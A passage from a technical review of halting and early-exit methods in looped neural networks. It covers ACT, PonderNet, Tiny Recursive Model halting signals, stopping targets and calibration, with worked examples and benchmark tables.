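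Huang and colleagues found a similar effect by changing how many iterations training could adjust. Ordinary training traces the final error back through every iteration. In a model trained with exactly five iterations, this produced states that did not last. When the model ran for 64 iterations, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, rose by more than 25%. It rose by at most 2% when they traced the error back through only the last two iterations. This may be because full training can fit the whole sequence of iterations to end well at the fifth, while shortened training has to improve whatever state the earlier iterations reach.

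This seems to conflict with Ren and Liu, who blame HRM's instability on a shortened training signal. But they restored stability by adding easier puzzles, without changing how they backpropagated the error. Ordinary text already mixes easy and hard predictions, so Huang and colleagues' models may have had the variety that HRM lacked. If so, a network trained with a shortened signal can still reach stable states, as long as some of its training inputs are close to solved.

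### Overthinking and its remedies

Overthinking in a looped network is easy to confuse with drift. Further iterations lost right answers in both HRM, which changed Sudokus it had already finished, and Aviss's model, whose accuracy fell. The number of layers limits overthinking in an early-exit network, but a loop can run for as long as its user allows, including for far more iterations than it was trained with.

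*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the two best-known remedies to Bansal and colleagues (2022). One re-injects the input at every iteration. The other changes the training loss so that outputs from different iterations agree, which encourages the state to reach a fixed point. Both aim to make extra iterations harmless, but neither determines when the network should stop, so Bansal and colleagues ran many iterations on every input to be sure that the state had settled.

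Random starting states, varied iteration counts, shortened training signals and easier training examples can all make the exact stopping point matter less. When they do, settling is also a more useful stopping signal, because a stable state is less likely to be only a pause. Even then, the network can settle on a wrong answer.

Tran and colleagues tried to choose the stopping point without relying on the state settling. They trained recurrent image networks to classify photographs and to predict whether each had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The program rotates the photographs itself, so the correct rotation is known even for unlabelled images. In testing, they ran the networks for up to 100 iterations, found the iteration at which the rotation predictions were most accurate, and used the classifications from that iteration.

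The approach assumes that the two tasks become harder together. Classification did need more iterations on noisier images. One network took 6 iterations to reach 60% accuracy on moderately noisy images and 13 on very noisy ones. But the procedure averages rotation accuracy over the whole test set and picks one stopping point for all of it, so it can adapt to a noisier set of images but cannot detect when the network is about to replace a right answer with a wrong one on a particular image.

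## Learned halting signals and the time taken to stop

A trained halting signal lets a network choose a stopping point for each input, whereas Tran and colleagues could choose only one for a whole test set. What the halting time indicates depends on how training shaped the signal, though researchers often read halting time as a sign of confidence or difficulty.

### Adaptive Computation Time

Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent networks in 2016, and Universal Transformers apply it to each word separately. It has five steps:

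1. After each iteration, a small output layer reads the internal state and produces a halting value between 0 and 1.
2. The network adds up these values and stops when the total reaches 1, less a small margin.
3. Each iteration gets a weight equal to its halting value, except that the last one gets whatever remains, so the weights add up to 1.
4. The result is the weighted average over all iterations.
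5. Training adds τ(*N* + *R*) to the loss, where *N* is the number of iterations, *R* is the last weight and τ is a price per iteration that the user chooses.

Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The total passes 1 at the third iteration, so the outputs are averaged with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the penalty is 3.3τ. These weights are not probabilities of stopping. If the three iterations gave "horse" probabilities of 0.38, 0.45 and 0.78, as the first three exits did for the odd-angled horse, the weighted average would be 0.535.

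Training cannot reduce *N* directly, because *N* changes only in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. Instead, training lowers *R* by raising the earlier halting values, until their sum reaches 1 an iteration sooner.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell's PonderNet (2021) replaces the average with a probability distribution over stopping times. After iteration *t*, the network outputs λ<sub>t</sub>, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped before. To stop at iteration *t*, it must first continue past every earlier iteration, so the probability of stopping there is:

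$$q_t = \lambda_t\prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j), \qquad q_T = \prod_{j<T}(1-\lambda_j)$$

The second formula covers the last permitted iteration, *T*, where the network has to stop. With stop probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 and a forced stop at the third iteration, the distribution is:

| Iteration | Probability of stopping if reached | Probability of reaching it | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
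|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 (forced) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If a network has probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 of halting at iterations 1, 2 and 3, its average halting time is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 iterations. PonderNet originally stopped at random according to these probabilities. Many later systems instead stop when the running total of the probabilities reaches a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 stops the network at the second iteration, and a threshold of 0.7 stops it at the third.

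The training loss weights the prediction loss *L*<sub>t</sub> at each iteration by the probability of stopping there:

$$L = \sum_t q_t L_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

For the horse, the three losses are 0.97, 0.80 and 0.25, and their weighted sum is 0.61. The network could lower this sum by always stopping at the third iteration. The second term discourages that by penalising the distance between *q* and a chosen prior distribution π. The prior is usually geometric, with the same chance of stopping at each iteration the network reaches, so earlier stops are more probable. β sets the strength of the penalty.

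### Saving computation or predicting correctness

ACT and PonderNet train the halting signal only through the prediction loss and the penalty, without labels for whether the current answer is right. A network may therefore stop early because its answer is already good or because more computation would not improve it, as when an early ACT network used little extra computation on random ID numbers.

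Suppose a network has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle however long it runs. Under ACT, the loss is lowest if the network stops immediately. If the halting signal instead estimates the probability that the current answer is right, the signal stays near 0.05 and the network runs for the maximum number of steps.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a puzzle solver with about 7 million parameters, has a halting signal that predicts whether its answer is correct. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents TRM as a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Ren and Liu found stuck at false fixed points. TRM holds a current answer and a separate working state. In each round, a two-layer network updates the working state six times and the answer once. Each step has three rounds, and TRM takes up to 16 steps.

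After each step, training compares the answer with the solution and adds a second loss for the halting signal *h*:

$$-\bigl[c\ln h + (1-c)\ln(1-h)\bigr]$$

Here *c* is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 if any part is wrong. If 70% of answers from similar states are right, the average loss is 0.69 for *h* = 0.5, 0.61 for *h* = 0.7 and 0.76 for *h* = 0.9. The loss is lowest when *h* equals the actual frequency of right answers, and the formula does not penalise computation. During training, TRM moves on to another puzzle when *h* exceeds 0.5. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, TRM ran all 16 steps regardless of *h*.

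HRM (*Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, 2025) had two outputs, one for halting and one for continuing. The training target for halting is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two outputs at the next step, so this output estimates the chance of being right if the network continues and stops at a good moment. For example, values of 0.3 for halting and 0.8 for continuing favour continuing. On a puzzle the network has little chance of solving, both would be near 0.05.

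Computing the target for continuing requires a second pass through the network at every training step. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed this target from TRM, accuracy on the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark rose from 86.1% to 87.4%. But TRM's remaining signal estimates only whether the current answer is right, so a low value could mean either that the puzzle needs more steps or that TRM will never solve it.

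Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, tested how well the signal identifies right answers. They trained TRM on several kinds of pencil puzzle. On 100 validation puzzles, the signal ended close to 1 on average for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. They then ran TRM 100 times on each puzzle, adding random noise to the state at every step, and compared ways of choosing among the answers:

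| Choice of answer | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random run | 80.0 |
| The most frequent answer | 86.2 |
| The run with the highest halting signal | 94.6 |
| Any run right (upper limit) | 96.0 |

Choosing an answer by the halting signal worked better than a vote because it could select a right answer that few runs had found. On one puzzle, 92 of the 100 runs stayed near the same wrong answer and only eight reached the right one. On Sudoku-Extreme, choosing by the halting signal raised accuracy from 87.28% to 98.75%.

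### Taking the first run to halt

In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) used the time at which the halting signal crosses its threshold instead of the signal's final value. Dillon trained three TRMs from different random starts and ran each on four rotated versions of every Sudoku, for 12 parallel runs per puzzle. The answer was the grid from the first run whose halting signal exceeded 0.5. On Sudoku-Extreme, this gave 97.2% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for averaging the probabilities from all 12 runs and about 85% for one run.

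The first-to-halt rule used a total of 18.5 steps per puzzle. Averaging used 192, because Dillon ran all 12 copies for the full 16 steps. Late in training, a single TRM halted after about four steps on average, so letting each copy stop on its own halting signal before averaging would have removed much of the difference.

At least one run halted at the first opportunity on 86.3% of puzzles, and accuracy on these was 99.2%. Accuracy was 78% on puzzles that took eight or more further steps. These figures and the overall accuracy imply an accuracy of about 85% on all puzzles without an immediate halt. As a yes-or-no predictor of correctness, an immediate halt would have an AUROC of about 0.82, because it occurred for 88% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

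Training explains much of this result. The first run to halt is the first whose estimated probability of being right exceeds 0.5, so choosing it already means choosing by estimated correctness. Dillon's measurements during training fit this explanation. As the network went from solving 10% of puzzles to solving 85%, the average number of steps before halting fell from 15.0 to 4.4. On failed puzzles, the signal usually stayed below 0.5, and fewer than 5% of these runs halted before step 8.

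Halting time could still add information beyond the signal. A run that halts at once and one that halts after eight steps have both passed the same threshold, yet their accuracies differ greatly. The difference might come from the time itself, or the early halts might have had signals near 0.99 and the late ones signals barely above 0.5. Dillon did not compare early and late halts with equal signals, or the first run to halt with the run that had the highest signal after a fixed number of steps. Sghaier and colleagues used the signal to select answers well without using timing.

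Dillon proposes that fast halting indicates a solution path without contradictions, and that the starting state determines which path a run takes. To get this variety within one network, Dillon trained a TRM with four parallel working states and updated the weights using only the state with the lowest loss on each puzzle. With just one state at test time, the network reached 96.9% accuracy, achieving most of the gain from 12 runs without having to race them.

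All of Dillon's tests used Sudoku, where a finished grid is correct if it keeps the given digits and has no conflicts. A small output layer can learn to recognise such a grid. The other puzzles that Sghaier and colleagues used also have rules that a finished answer must satisfy.

An answer to a factual question may contain no evidence that it is correct. A network asked for Australia's capital could quickly answer "Sydney" every time, and this wrong answer has the same form as the right one, "Canberra". Similarly, Baldock and colleagues found images for which a network reached a stable but wrong answer early. A halting signal could still be trained on such tasks using labels for right and wrong answers, but it would have to learn which kinds of question the network gets wrong, not just recognise a valid solution.

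Even puzzles can have unreliable labels. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, found that many of TRM's answers marked wrong on a maze benchmark were valid routes that differed from the reference route. Training a halting signal on exact matches would teach the model to keep computing after finding one of these routes.

### When the halting signal shapes the trajectory

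PonderNet's training loss weights each iteration's prediction error by the probability of stopping at that iteration. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, argue that this mixes selecting a stopping point with shaping the states to select from, since both depend on the gate, the layer that produces the halting signal.

With stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, an error at the first iteration counts half as much in the training loss as one at the second. If the gate lowers the first probability to 0.02, errors there barely affect the loss, so training does little to improve the first state's predictions. They stay poor, which pushes the gate further toward later iterations. The gate also gives later iterations more weight on hard inputs, so the early states receive little training on them.

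Popescu and colleagues separated loss weighting from stopping by using fixed loss weights. One set weighted all six iterations equally. Another followed a geometric prior with a stopping rate of 0.3, which gives weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and, for the remainder, 0.17. The networks learned no stopping rule, so after training the researchers added a readout that stopped when a simple measure, such as entropy or the gap between the two highest class scores, crossed a threshold.

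The main task was arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, "+ 20 − 9 4" means 20 + (9 − 4) = 25, so the answer is 2. Expressions had up to ten operations, and the network had to infer the length from the expression itself. The table shows the average number of iterations needed to reach two levels of accuracy, over three training runs:

| Loss weights in training | Stopping rule | Iterations for 95% | Iterations for 98% |
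|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Same depth for all inputs | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Fixed, equal | Score gap | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| One-layer gate, equal prior | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Two-layer gate, equal prior | Gate | 4.30 | Not reached |
| Fixed, geometric | Same depth for all inputs | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed, geometric | Score gap | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| One-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
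| Two-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

With the geometric weights, even running the same number of iterations on every input was more efficient than using the learned gates. The comparison also favored the gates, because Popescu and colleagues chose the best β for each gate but used one simple readout throughout for the fixed weights.

One network trained with a gate was only 76.1% accurate after all six iterations, compared with 100.0% for a network trained with the fixed geometric weights. Because the gated network was less accurate even when it ran every iteration, stopping at the wrong time does not explain the gates' results.

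A further test froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to their states, so the gates could choose when to stop but could not change the trajectory. On the trajectory from fixed weights, the new gates came close to the accuracy of the last iteration with much less computation, although the simple readouts were still competitive. On the trajectory from a network trained with a gate, they did about as well as the original gate. A gate can therefore learn to stop well when the states are good, and the weakness comes mainly from the trajectory that joint training produces.

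The size of the advantage may depend on the settings. As β increases, the gate's probabilities move towards the prior, and the loss approaches the fixed-weight loss. Popescu and colleagues tried β only up to 0.1 with the geometric prior, so a stronger penalty might have helped. Fixed weights also need tuning, since a stopping rate of 0.7 put so much weight on the first iteration that later states deteriorated.

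Among the readouts, confidence worked better than settling. On the geometric network, stopping based on the highest class probability kept accuracy at 100.0%, took 1.26 iterations on average, and ran 1.36 times as fast as using all six iterations. Stopping when the state barely moved took 5.80 iterations and was slower than using no stopping rule, because measuring the movement also takes time.

### Halting in pretrained language models

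Popescu and colleagues then compared Ouro's own gate with simple readouts on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using both sizes of the model. In each of the 12 cases, they chose the best simple readout on validation questions and tested it on other questions. The chosen readout was more accurate than the gate in five cases and used fewer iterations in seven. It did both in three cases. For example, with the smaller model on the commonsense test HellaSwag, the readout reached 72.9% accuracy with 3.13 iterations, while the gate reached 72.8% with 3.94. In three other cases, the gate was at least as accurate as the readout and used fewer iterations.

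Most differences in accuracy were below one percentage point and came from single runs. No readout was best in every case, so a user would have to choose one for each model and task, while the gate needs only a threshold.

These tests cannot show whether joint training harmed Ouro's trajectory, because Popescu and colleagues did not retrain the model with fixed weights. Unlike their small networks, Ouro also has a second training stage, which freezes the rest of the model and trains the gate to predict whether another iteration would reduce the loss. The gate no longer shapes the trajectory during this stage.

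Adding a gate to a finished model avoids the problem but can create another. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, looped three middle layers of a frozen language model with 1.7 billion parameters, adding a small memory of earlier iterations, and compared halting methods on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| One iteration for every question | 50.0 | 1.00 |
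| Two iterations for every question | 54.7 | 2.00 |
| Eight iterations for every question | 53.6 | 8.00 |
| ACT | 50.0 | 1.00 |
| PonderNet | 50.0 | 1.00 |
| Confidence (margin) | 54.1 | 5.63 |
| RecurTrace | 56.9 | 2.04 |

ACT and PonderNet stopped after one iteration on every question, so their halting time contained no information about difficulty or correctness. This happened even when the penalty for further iterations was a hundred times smaller. Few questions benefited from more iterations, so the penalty outweighed the occasional gain. Wang and colleagues note that this does not show that the methods fail in networks trained with them from the start.

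The confidence rule also did worse here than running two iterations on every question, so its success on modular arithmetic does not extend to every looped model. The arithmetic networks had learned to give a useful answer after each iteration, and their answers at full depth were nearly always right. The language model got almost half the MathQA questions wrong at every depth.

RecurTrace trains its halting signal on a label that records whether any deeper iteration would reduce the loss by more than a set margin. It also requires at least two iterations, because it too would otherwise mostly stop after one. Of the 2,400 questions, 97.3% stopped at two iterations and about 65 went further. Of those 65, 56 changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. These changes account for the whole gain over two fixed iterations.

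### Auxiliary introspection networks

Some designs use a separate network to control how much computation the model does. *Mind Over Body* (2025), by Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis, describes the MIND model, which has a prediction network and an "introspection network". The introspection network uses the activity in the prediction network's layers to select which of them to run repeatedly. Each selected layer repeats until its state changes by less than a set fraction or it reaches a limit on repetitions.

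Despite its name, the introspection network outputs a choice of layers rather than an estimate of error, and it has no training target for the quality of the prediction. Its loss adds up the computation used and the number of layers chosen, and the two networks train together on the prediction loss plus this penalty. Like a gate in ACT, the introspection network learns where extra computation reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

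In one of Mathur and colleagues' experiments, a model saw a pattern of dots and a shifted copy, and had to name the direction of the shift. More random patterns were harder, and the model used more layers on them, but its errors were spread randomly across the levels of difficulty. This suggests that the number of layers would have been a poor predictor of errors. The extra computation may have compensated for the difficulty, as it should in an adaptive network.

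### Halting time as a measure of difficulty

Halting time can be a useful measure of difficulty even when it predicts errors poorly. In RecurTrace, with a threshold that allowed more iterations, the model averaged 3.10 iterations on questions it got wrong after one iteration and 2.50 on the others. Sudoku allows finer comparisons because a conventional solver can measure difficulty separately.

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, October 2026) reports the largest such comparison, which used 42,023 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and two looped networks. Neither network has a learned halting signal. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) halts when its state stops changing. Park and Rusch's own Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR) treats the numbers in each token's state as pairs that can rotate together without affecting the answer, and halts when the state stops changing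 apart from this rotation.

Both networks tended to take longer on harder puzzles, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between halting time and the number of blank cells was 0.356 for QRR and 0.201 for FPRM. The correlation with the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack was similar, at 0.365 for QRR and 0.202 for FPRM. Squaring these values suggests that either measure of difficulty accounts for about 13% of the variation in the rank order of QRR's halting times and 4% for FPRM's.

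In this comparison, Park and Rusch call a puzzle "certified" if the network halted within 35,000 steps. Certification means only that the network's state met the settling rule, and doesn't involve checking the grid against the rules of Sudoku. FPRM halted on every puzzle, but 8.9% of its grids were wrong. QRR halted on 98.0% of puzzles, and only 0.1% of those grids were wrong. Its accuracy over all puzzles was 97.9%, so it got almost none of the puzzles right when it didn't halt. Halting was therefore an excellent guide to correctness for QRR, although the time it took to halt was only a weak guide to difficulty.

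Other Sudoku studies found both stronger and weaker relationships. Dillon found a correlation of 0.61 between TRM's halting time and the number of steps a backtracking solver needed, or 0.73 after training with four working states. Krishna and colleagues recorded when TRM first produced the right grid, whether or not it would have halted there, and found almost no correlation with the puzzles' published difficulty ratings.

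*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) tested a network that repeatedly adjusts its state to reduce the mismatch between its layers. The paper measured each puzzle's difficulty by the number of rounds of deduction a solver needs when it fills in every cell that is already forced in each round. This number had a correlation of 0.85 with the time the network took to solve the puzzle.

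| Study | Network | Time measured | Measure of difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Circular Predictive Coding* | Predictive coding | First right grid | Rounds of deduction | 0.85 |
| Dillon | TRM, four working states | Halting | Solver steps | 0.73 |
| Dillon | TRM | Halting | Solver steps | 0.61 |
| Park and Rusch | QRR | Halting | Solver backtracks | 0.37 |
| Park and Rusch | FPRM | Halting | Solver backtracks | 0.20 |
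| Krishna and colleagues | TRM | First right grid | Published rating | −0.10 |

These values are not directly comparable because Dillon used ordinary correlations, which a few very long runs can raise, while Park and Rusch used rank correlations. The values also depend on the choice of puzzles. The predictive-coding study used puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, whereas Krishna and colleagues took all of theirs from a single list of extremely hard ones, which leaves little difference in difficulty to detect.

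The puzzles that are hard for a network may also differ from those that are hard for a conventional solver. The number of rounds of deduction should matter most for a network that fills in the grid one deduction at a time, as the predictive-coding network appeared to do. For TRM, the time may depend more on whether the starting state lies near the solution. Dillon's four working states and the noisy runs of Sghaier and colleagues both show that the same puzzle can be solved quickly from one starting state and not at all from another.

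A step limit further complicates the use of halting time. Krishna and colleagues ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other. The first version eventually solved 283 of the 408 puzzles that were unsolved at step 16, and half of those 283 were solved by step 62.

At step 16, one part of the state was still changing by a median of 76% per step on the puzzles that this version solved later, compared with 2.5% on those it had already solved. Once the network found a solution, the change per step dropped sharply, and in 859 of 875 cases it never lost the solution. But the state also kept changing on the 125 puzzles that the network never solved, and at step 16 these looked much like those it solved later.

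## The difference between being right and having nothing to gain from more computation

A network can be very unsure of an answer that more computation would not improve. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that read the source text of Wikipedia one character at a time and predicted the next character. The entropy of its predictions was high at two ID numbers, because nothing earlier in the text determines the digits, but the number of iterations did not rise. Graves found this unsurprising, since more iterations would not have improved the predictions.

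The network did the reverse at full stops and commas, where it ran more iterations even though the next character is almost always a space and therefore easy to predict. Graves suggests that the extra iterations helped it predict the next word or clause. The ID-number result comes from a plot of one network on one passage, and Adaptive Computation Time hardly changed the average error on this task. Still, Graves hoped that computing time would separate structure from noise better than entropy does.

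### A target for stopping

An answer is right if it matches the label. A network has nothing to gain from more computation if no later exit would correct a wrong answer. For a photograph that shows both a dog and a horse, the probability of being right might stay at 0.5 at every exit, so more computation wouldn't help even though uncertainty is high. More computation can still help with a dog photographed from behind, where the probability might already be fairly high at 0.8 but rise to 0.97 at later exits.

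Kubaty and colleagues define the ideal decision at exit *m* of a network with *M* exits, where *y* is the label and *y*<sub>m</sub> is the exit's answer:

$$\text{stop}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_m = y, \text{ or } y_e \neq y \text{ for every exit } e \text{ from } m \text{ to } M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here are the values for four invented inputs and three exits:

| Input | Answers at exits 1 to 3 | Is the answer right? | Should the network stop? |
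|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | right, right, right | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slow | wrong, wrong, right | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Hopeless | wrong, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Lost | wrong, right, wrong | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

The hopeless input should leave at the first exit, because later exits would use more computation and still give a wrong answer. The lost input should leave at exit 2. If it continues to exit 3, the value there is also 1 because no exits remain, even though the answer is now wrong.

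Some measures, such as the one in *COSEE* (2024), which describes a training method for early-exit networks, count any exit with a wrong answer as premature. By that measure, stopping at exit 1 with a wrong answer is a mistake even if every later exit would also be wrong.

The ideal decision depends on the label and on later answers, so a network can only learn to predict it from labelled examples. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) tried a target that needs no labels, training a small readout on the looped language model Ouro to predict after each iteration whether the model's answer would stay the same from then on. This target differs from the ideal decision for the lost input. It is 0 at exit 2 because the right answer is about to change, so the readout learns to continue past that exit.

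On 8,517 multiple-choice test questions, Pagadala's readout had no demonstrated advantage over a training-free threshold on the KL divergence between successive predictions. On Social IQa, a benchmark Pagadala had not used to develop the readout, stopping early lowered accuracy by 3.26 percentage points.

### A price for each further step

Kubaty and colleagues' target is 0 whether the right answer comes at the next exit or ten exits later. A rule that weighs accuracy against computation must specify how much computation a given gain in accuracy justifies. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) states the principle behind such rules, that intermediate computations matter only through their effect on the final decision and the resources they use.

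Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade, a series of separate models of increasing size. With two models, the system should run the larger one on input *x* if:

$$P(\text{larger model right} \mid x) - P(\text{smaller model right} \mid x) > c$$

Here *c* is the price of running the larger model, in units of accuracy. If a wrong answer costs a user one dollar and the extra computation costs five cents, *c* is 0.05. The table applies this price to each exit after the first in an early-exit network. It gives invented probabilities of being right, with the value after subtracting the price in brackets:

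| Input | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Best exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.97 (0.87) | 3 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.50 (0.40) | 1 |
| Early gain | 0.60 (0.60) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.83 (0.73) | 2 |
| Late gain | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.31 (0.26) | 0.70 (0.60) | 3 |

No single confidence threshold works well for both the fairly sure input and the ambiguous one. A threshold low enough to stop computation on the ambiguous input at 0.50 also stops it on the fairly sure input at 0.80, before its two worthwhile improvements. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which applies optimal stopping to the written reasoning of language models, similarly argues that two equally correct partial solutions can require different stopping decisions. It interprets the penalty for each additional token as the rise in confidence needed to justify generating it.

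On the late-gain input, a rule that looks only one step ahead stops at exit 1 because the second exit adds just 0.01, which is less than the compute penalty. It therefore misses the large gain at exit 3. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) studies networks that refine their internal state several times before choosing an action, for example for a robot. It notes that stopping at the first gain below the penalty is optimal if gains never grow from one step to the next. If they do grow, a later gain can justify a step whose own gain is too small.

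Several looped language models learn when to stop from how much one more iteration reduces the loss. Ouro's halting signal is trained this way in its second stage, with a target that Zhu and colleagues describe as greedy. *CHASE* (2026) uses a similar target that favours continuing only if the next iteration reduces the loss by more than a set minimum. Both could stop too soon on an input where the loss falls only after several more iterations. RecurTrace's label avoids this because it is based on all deeper iterations.

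The computation a step actually takes also depends on how the model runs. Language models often process many sequences together, and a batch runs until its slowest token stops, so stopping the other tokens sooner saves nothing. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, measured this in a model with 370 million parameters. Tokens stopped after 2.8 iterations on average, but batches of 32 sequences ran for 4.4. The model clearly beat one without a halting signal when both ran 2.8 iterations on average, but the lead almost disappeared when the comparison used 4.4.

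### Whether calibration makes later exits better

Many researchers have tried to improve early-exit networks by calibrating each exit. Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough. They start with the extreme case in which every exit gives the true class probabilities for every input. All exits would then be identical, and the network could always stop at the first one.

That conclusion follows from their definition of canonical calibration, which is stricter than usual. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) uses the term for a weaker requirement, that among all inputs given the same predicted probabilities, each class should occur as often as predicted. An exit that always outputs the overall class frequencies satisfies this requirement but, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out, is no more accurate than chance. A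 later exit could satisfy the same requirement and be far more accurate. The extreme case therefore applies to perfect predictors rather than to calibrated ones in the usual sense. It does show that early exits are worth keeping only if they differ from the best possible predictor.

Ordinary confidence calibration applies only to the highest class probability. Suppose an exit gives "horse" a probability of 0.70 for a group of images, and 70% of them are horses. The exit could give dog and deer 0.15 each, or give dog 0.299 and deer 0.001, and its confidence would be equally well calibrated. But for an image of a deer, the loss −ln *p* is 1.9 with the even split and 6.9 with the uneven one. A later exit can therefore have perfectly calibrated confidence and a much higher loss than an earlier one.

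This example matters less to a user who only needs the top answer to be right. Kubaty and colleagues show that calibrated confidence determines the average error rate of the top answer. But calibration does not guarantee that later exits are more accurate. An exit with an average confidence and accuracy of 80% could come before one with an average confidence and accuracy of 60%, and both could be perfectly calibrated.

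Refinement guarantees improvement on average. It requires each exit to be calibrated on certain groups of inputs, and each later exit to divide the earlier groups into smaller ones without mixing them. Suppose the first exit treats 100 images, 60 of horses and 40 of dogs, as one group and gives "horse" a probability of 0.60 for all of them. The second exit splits them into two groups of 50. It gives "horse" 0.90 in one group, which contains 45 horses, and 0.30 in the other, which contains 15. Both exits are calibrated, but accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.47. In general, the fall in average loss equals the information that the finer grouping adds about the label.

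The guarantee applies to the average of each group, so individual images can still get worse. For the 15 horses in the second group, the probability of the right class fell from 0.60 at the first exit to 0.30 at the second. Refinement is thus weaker than conditional monotonicity, which requires that no input gets worse. A later exit can also improve without refinement. If the first exit groups images by colour and the second by shape, the second may be much more accurate without subdividing the first exit's groups.

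A larger problem is that this property is hard to check in a real network. Kubaty and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how fine the groups are would be nearly impossible for inputs such as images, and they propose no method for making exits refine one another.

### Exits that share their mistakes

To turn the ideal decision into a probability, Kubaty and colleagues add the chance that the present answer is right to the chance that all remaining answers, including the present one, are wrong:

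$$P(\text{stop}_m = 1 \mid x) = P(y_m = y \mid x) + \prod_{e=m}^{M} P(y_e \neq y \mid x)$$

The product assumes that the exits err independently on a given input. Suppose the label of the photograph with two animals is equally likely to be "dog" or "horse", and all three exits answer "horse". The first exit is right with probability 0.5, and all three are wrong together with probability 0.5, so the true probability that stopping is ideal is 1. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.625, which is too low for an input where more computation would not help.

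Shared mistakes are common enough that *Unsupervised Early Exit in DNNs with Multiple Exits* (2022), which studied online reviews, has a separate category for inputs on which all exits give the same wrong answer. The proof behind the patience rule is also vulnerable to shared mistakes.

One result based on the formula still holds. Kubaty and colleagues prove that under refinement, the average probability that stopping is ideal never falls from one exit to the next. The proof requires that the chance of all remaining exits being wrong never falls as the network passes each exit. This is true even when exits share mistakes, because removing an exit can't lower the chance that all the remaining ones are wrong.

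### Predicting when to stop

Kubaty and colleagues froze trained early-exit networks and, on separate labelled images, recorded whether stopping at each exit would have been ideal. They then trained a small two-layer network at each exit to predict this from the probabilities of the five leading classes at the current exit and of the same classes at earlier exits. The experiments do not rely on the product formula or on refinement. The predictors added about 0.001% to the computation of one network.

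Kubaty and colleagues call this task early-exit failure prediction and score it by AUROC, with the ideal decision to stop in place of correctness. For a Multi-Scale DenseNet on CIFAR-100, they compared accuracy at three computing budgets:

| Score used for stopping | Accuracy at 25% of computation | At 50% | At 75% | ECE | AUROC for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
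| After temperature scaling | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Stopping predictor | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The predictor was the most accurate at every budget, but its advantage over temperature scaling shrank from 1.35 percentage points at the smallest budget to 0.12 at the largest. On ImageNet, its advantage at 25% of the computation was 0.8 points for both networks tested.

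The predictor's ECE was more than seven times that of the calibrated network because ECE compares the score with how often the answer is right, while the predictor estimates how often the network should stop. The network should also stop on inputs it would get wrong even with more computation. A fairer test of the predictor's calibration would compare its score with how often stopping was ideal.

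Part of the gain could come simply from adding a trained predictor with access to earlier exits. To test this, Kubaty and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor to estimate only whether the current answer was right. On Tiny ImageNet, with a 34-layer network, the results were:

| Score used for stopping | Accuracy at 25% of computation | At 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 48.20 | 65.66 | 0.13 |
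| Predictor of being right | 49.12 | 66.58 | 0.01 |
| Predictor of when to stop | 50.67 | 67.03 | 0.26 |

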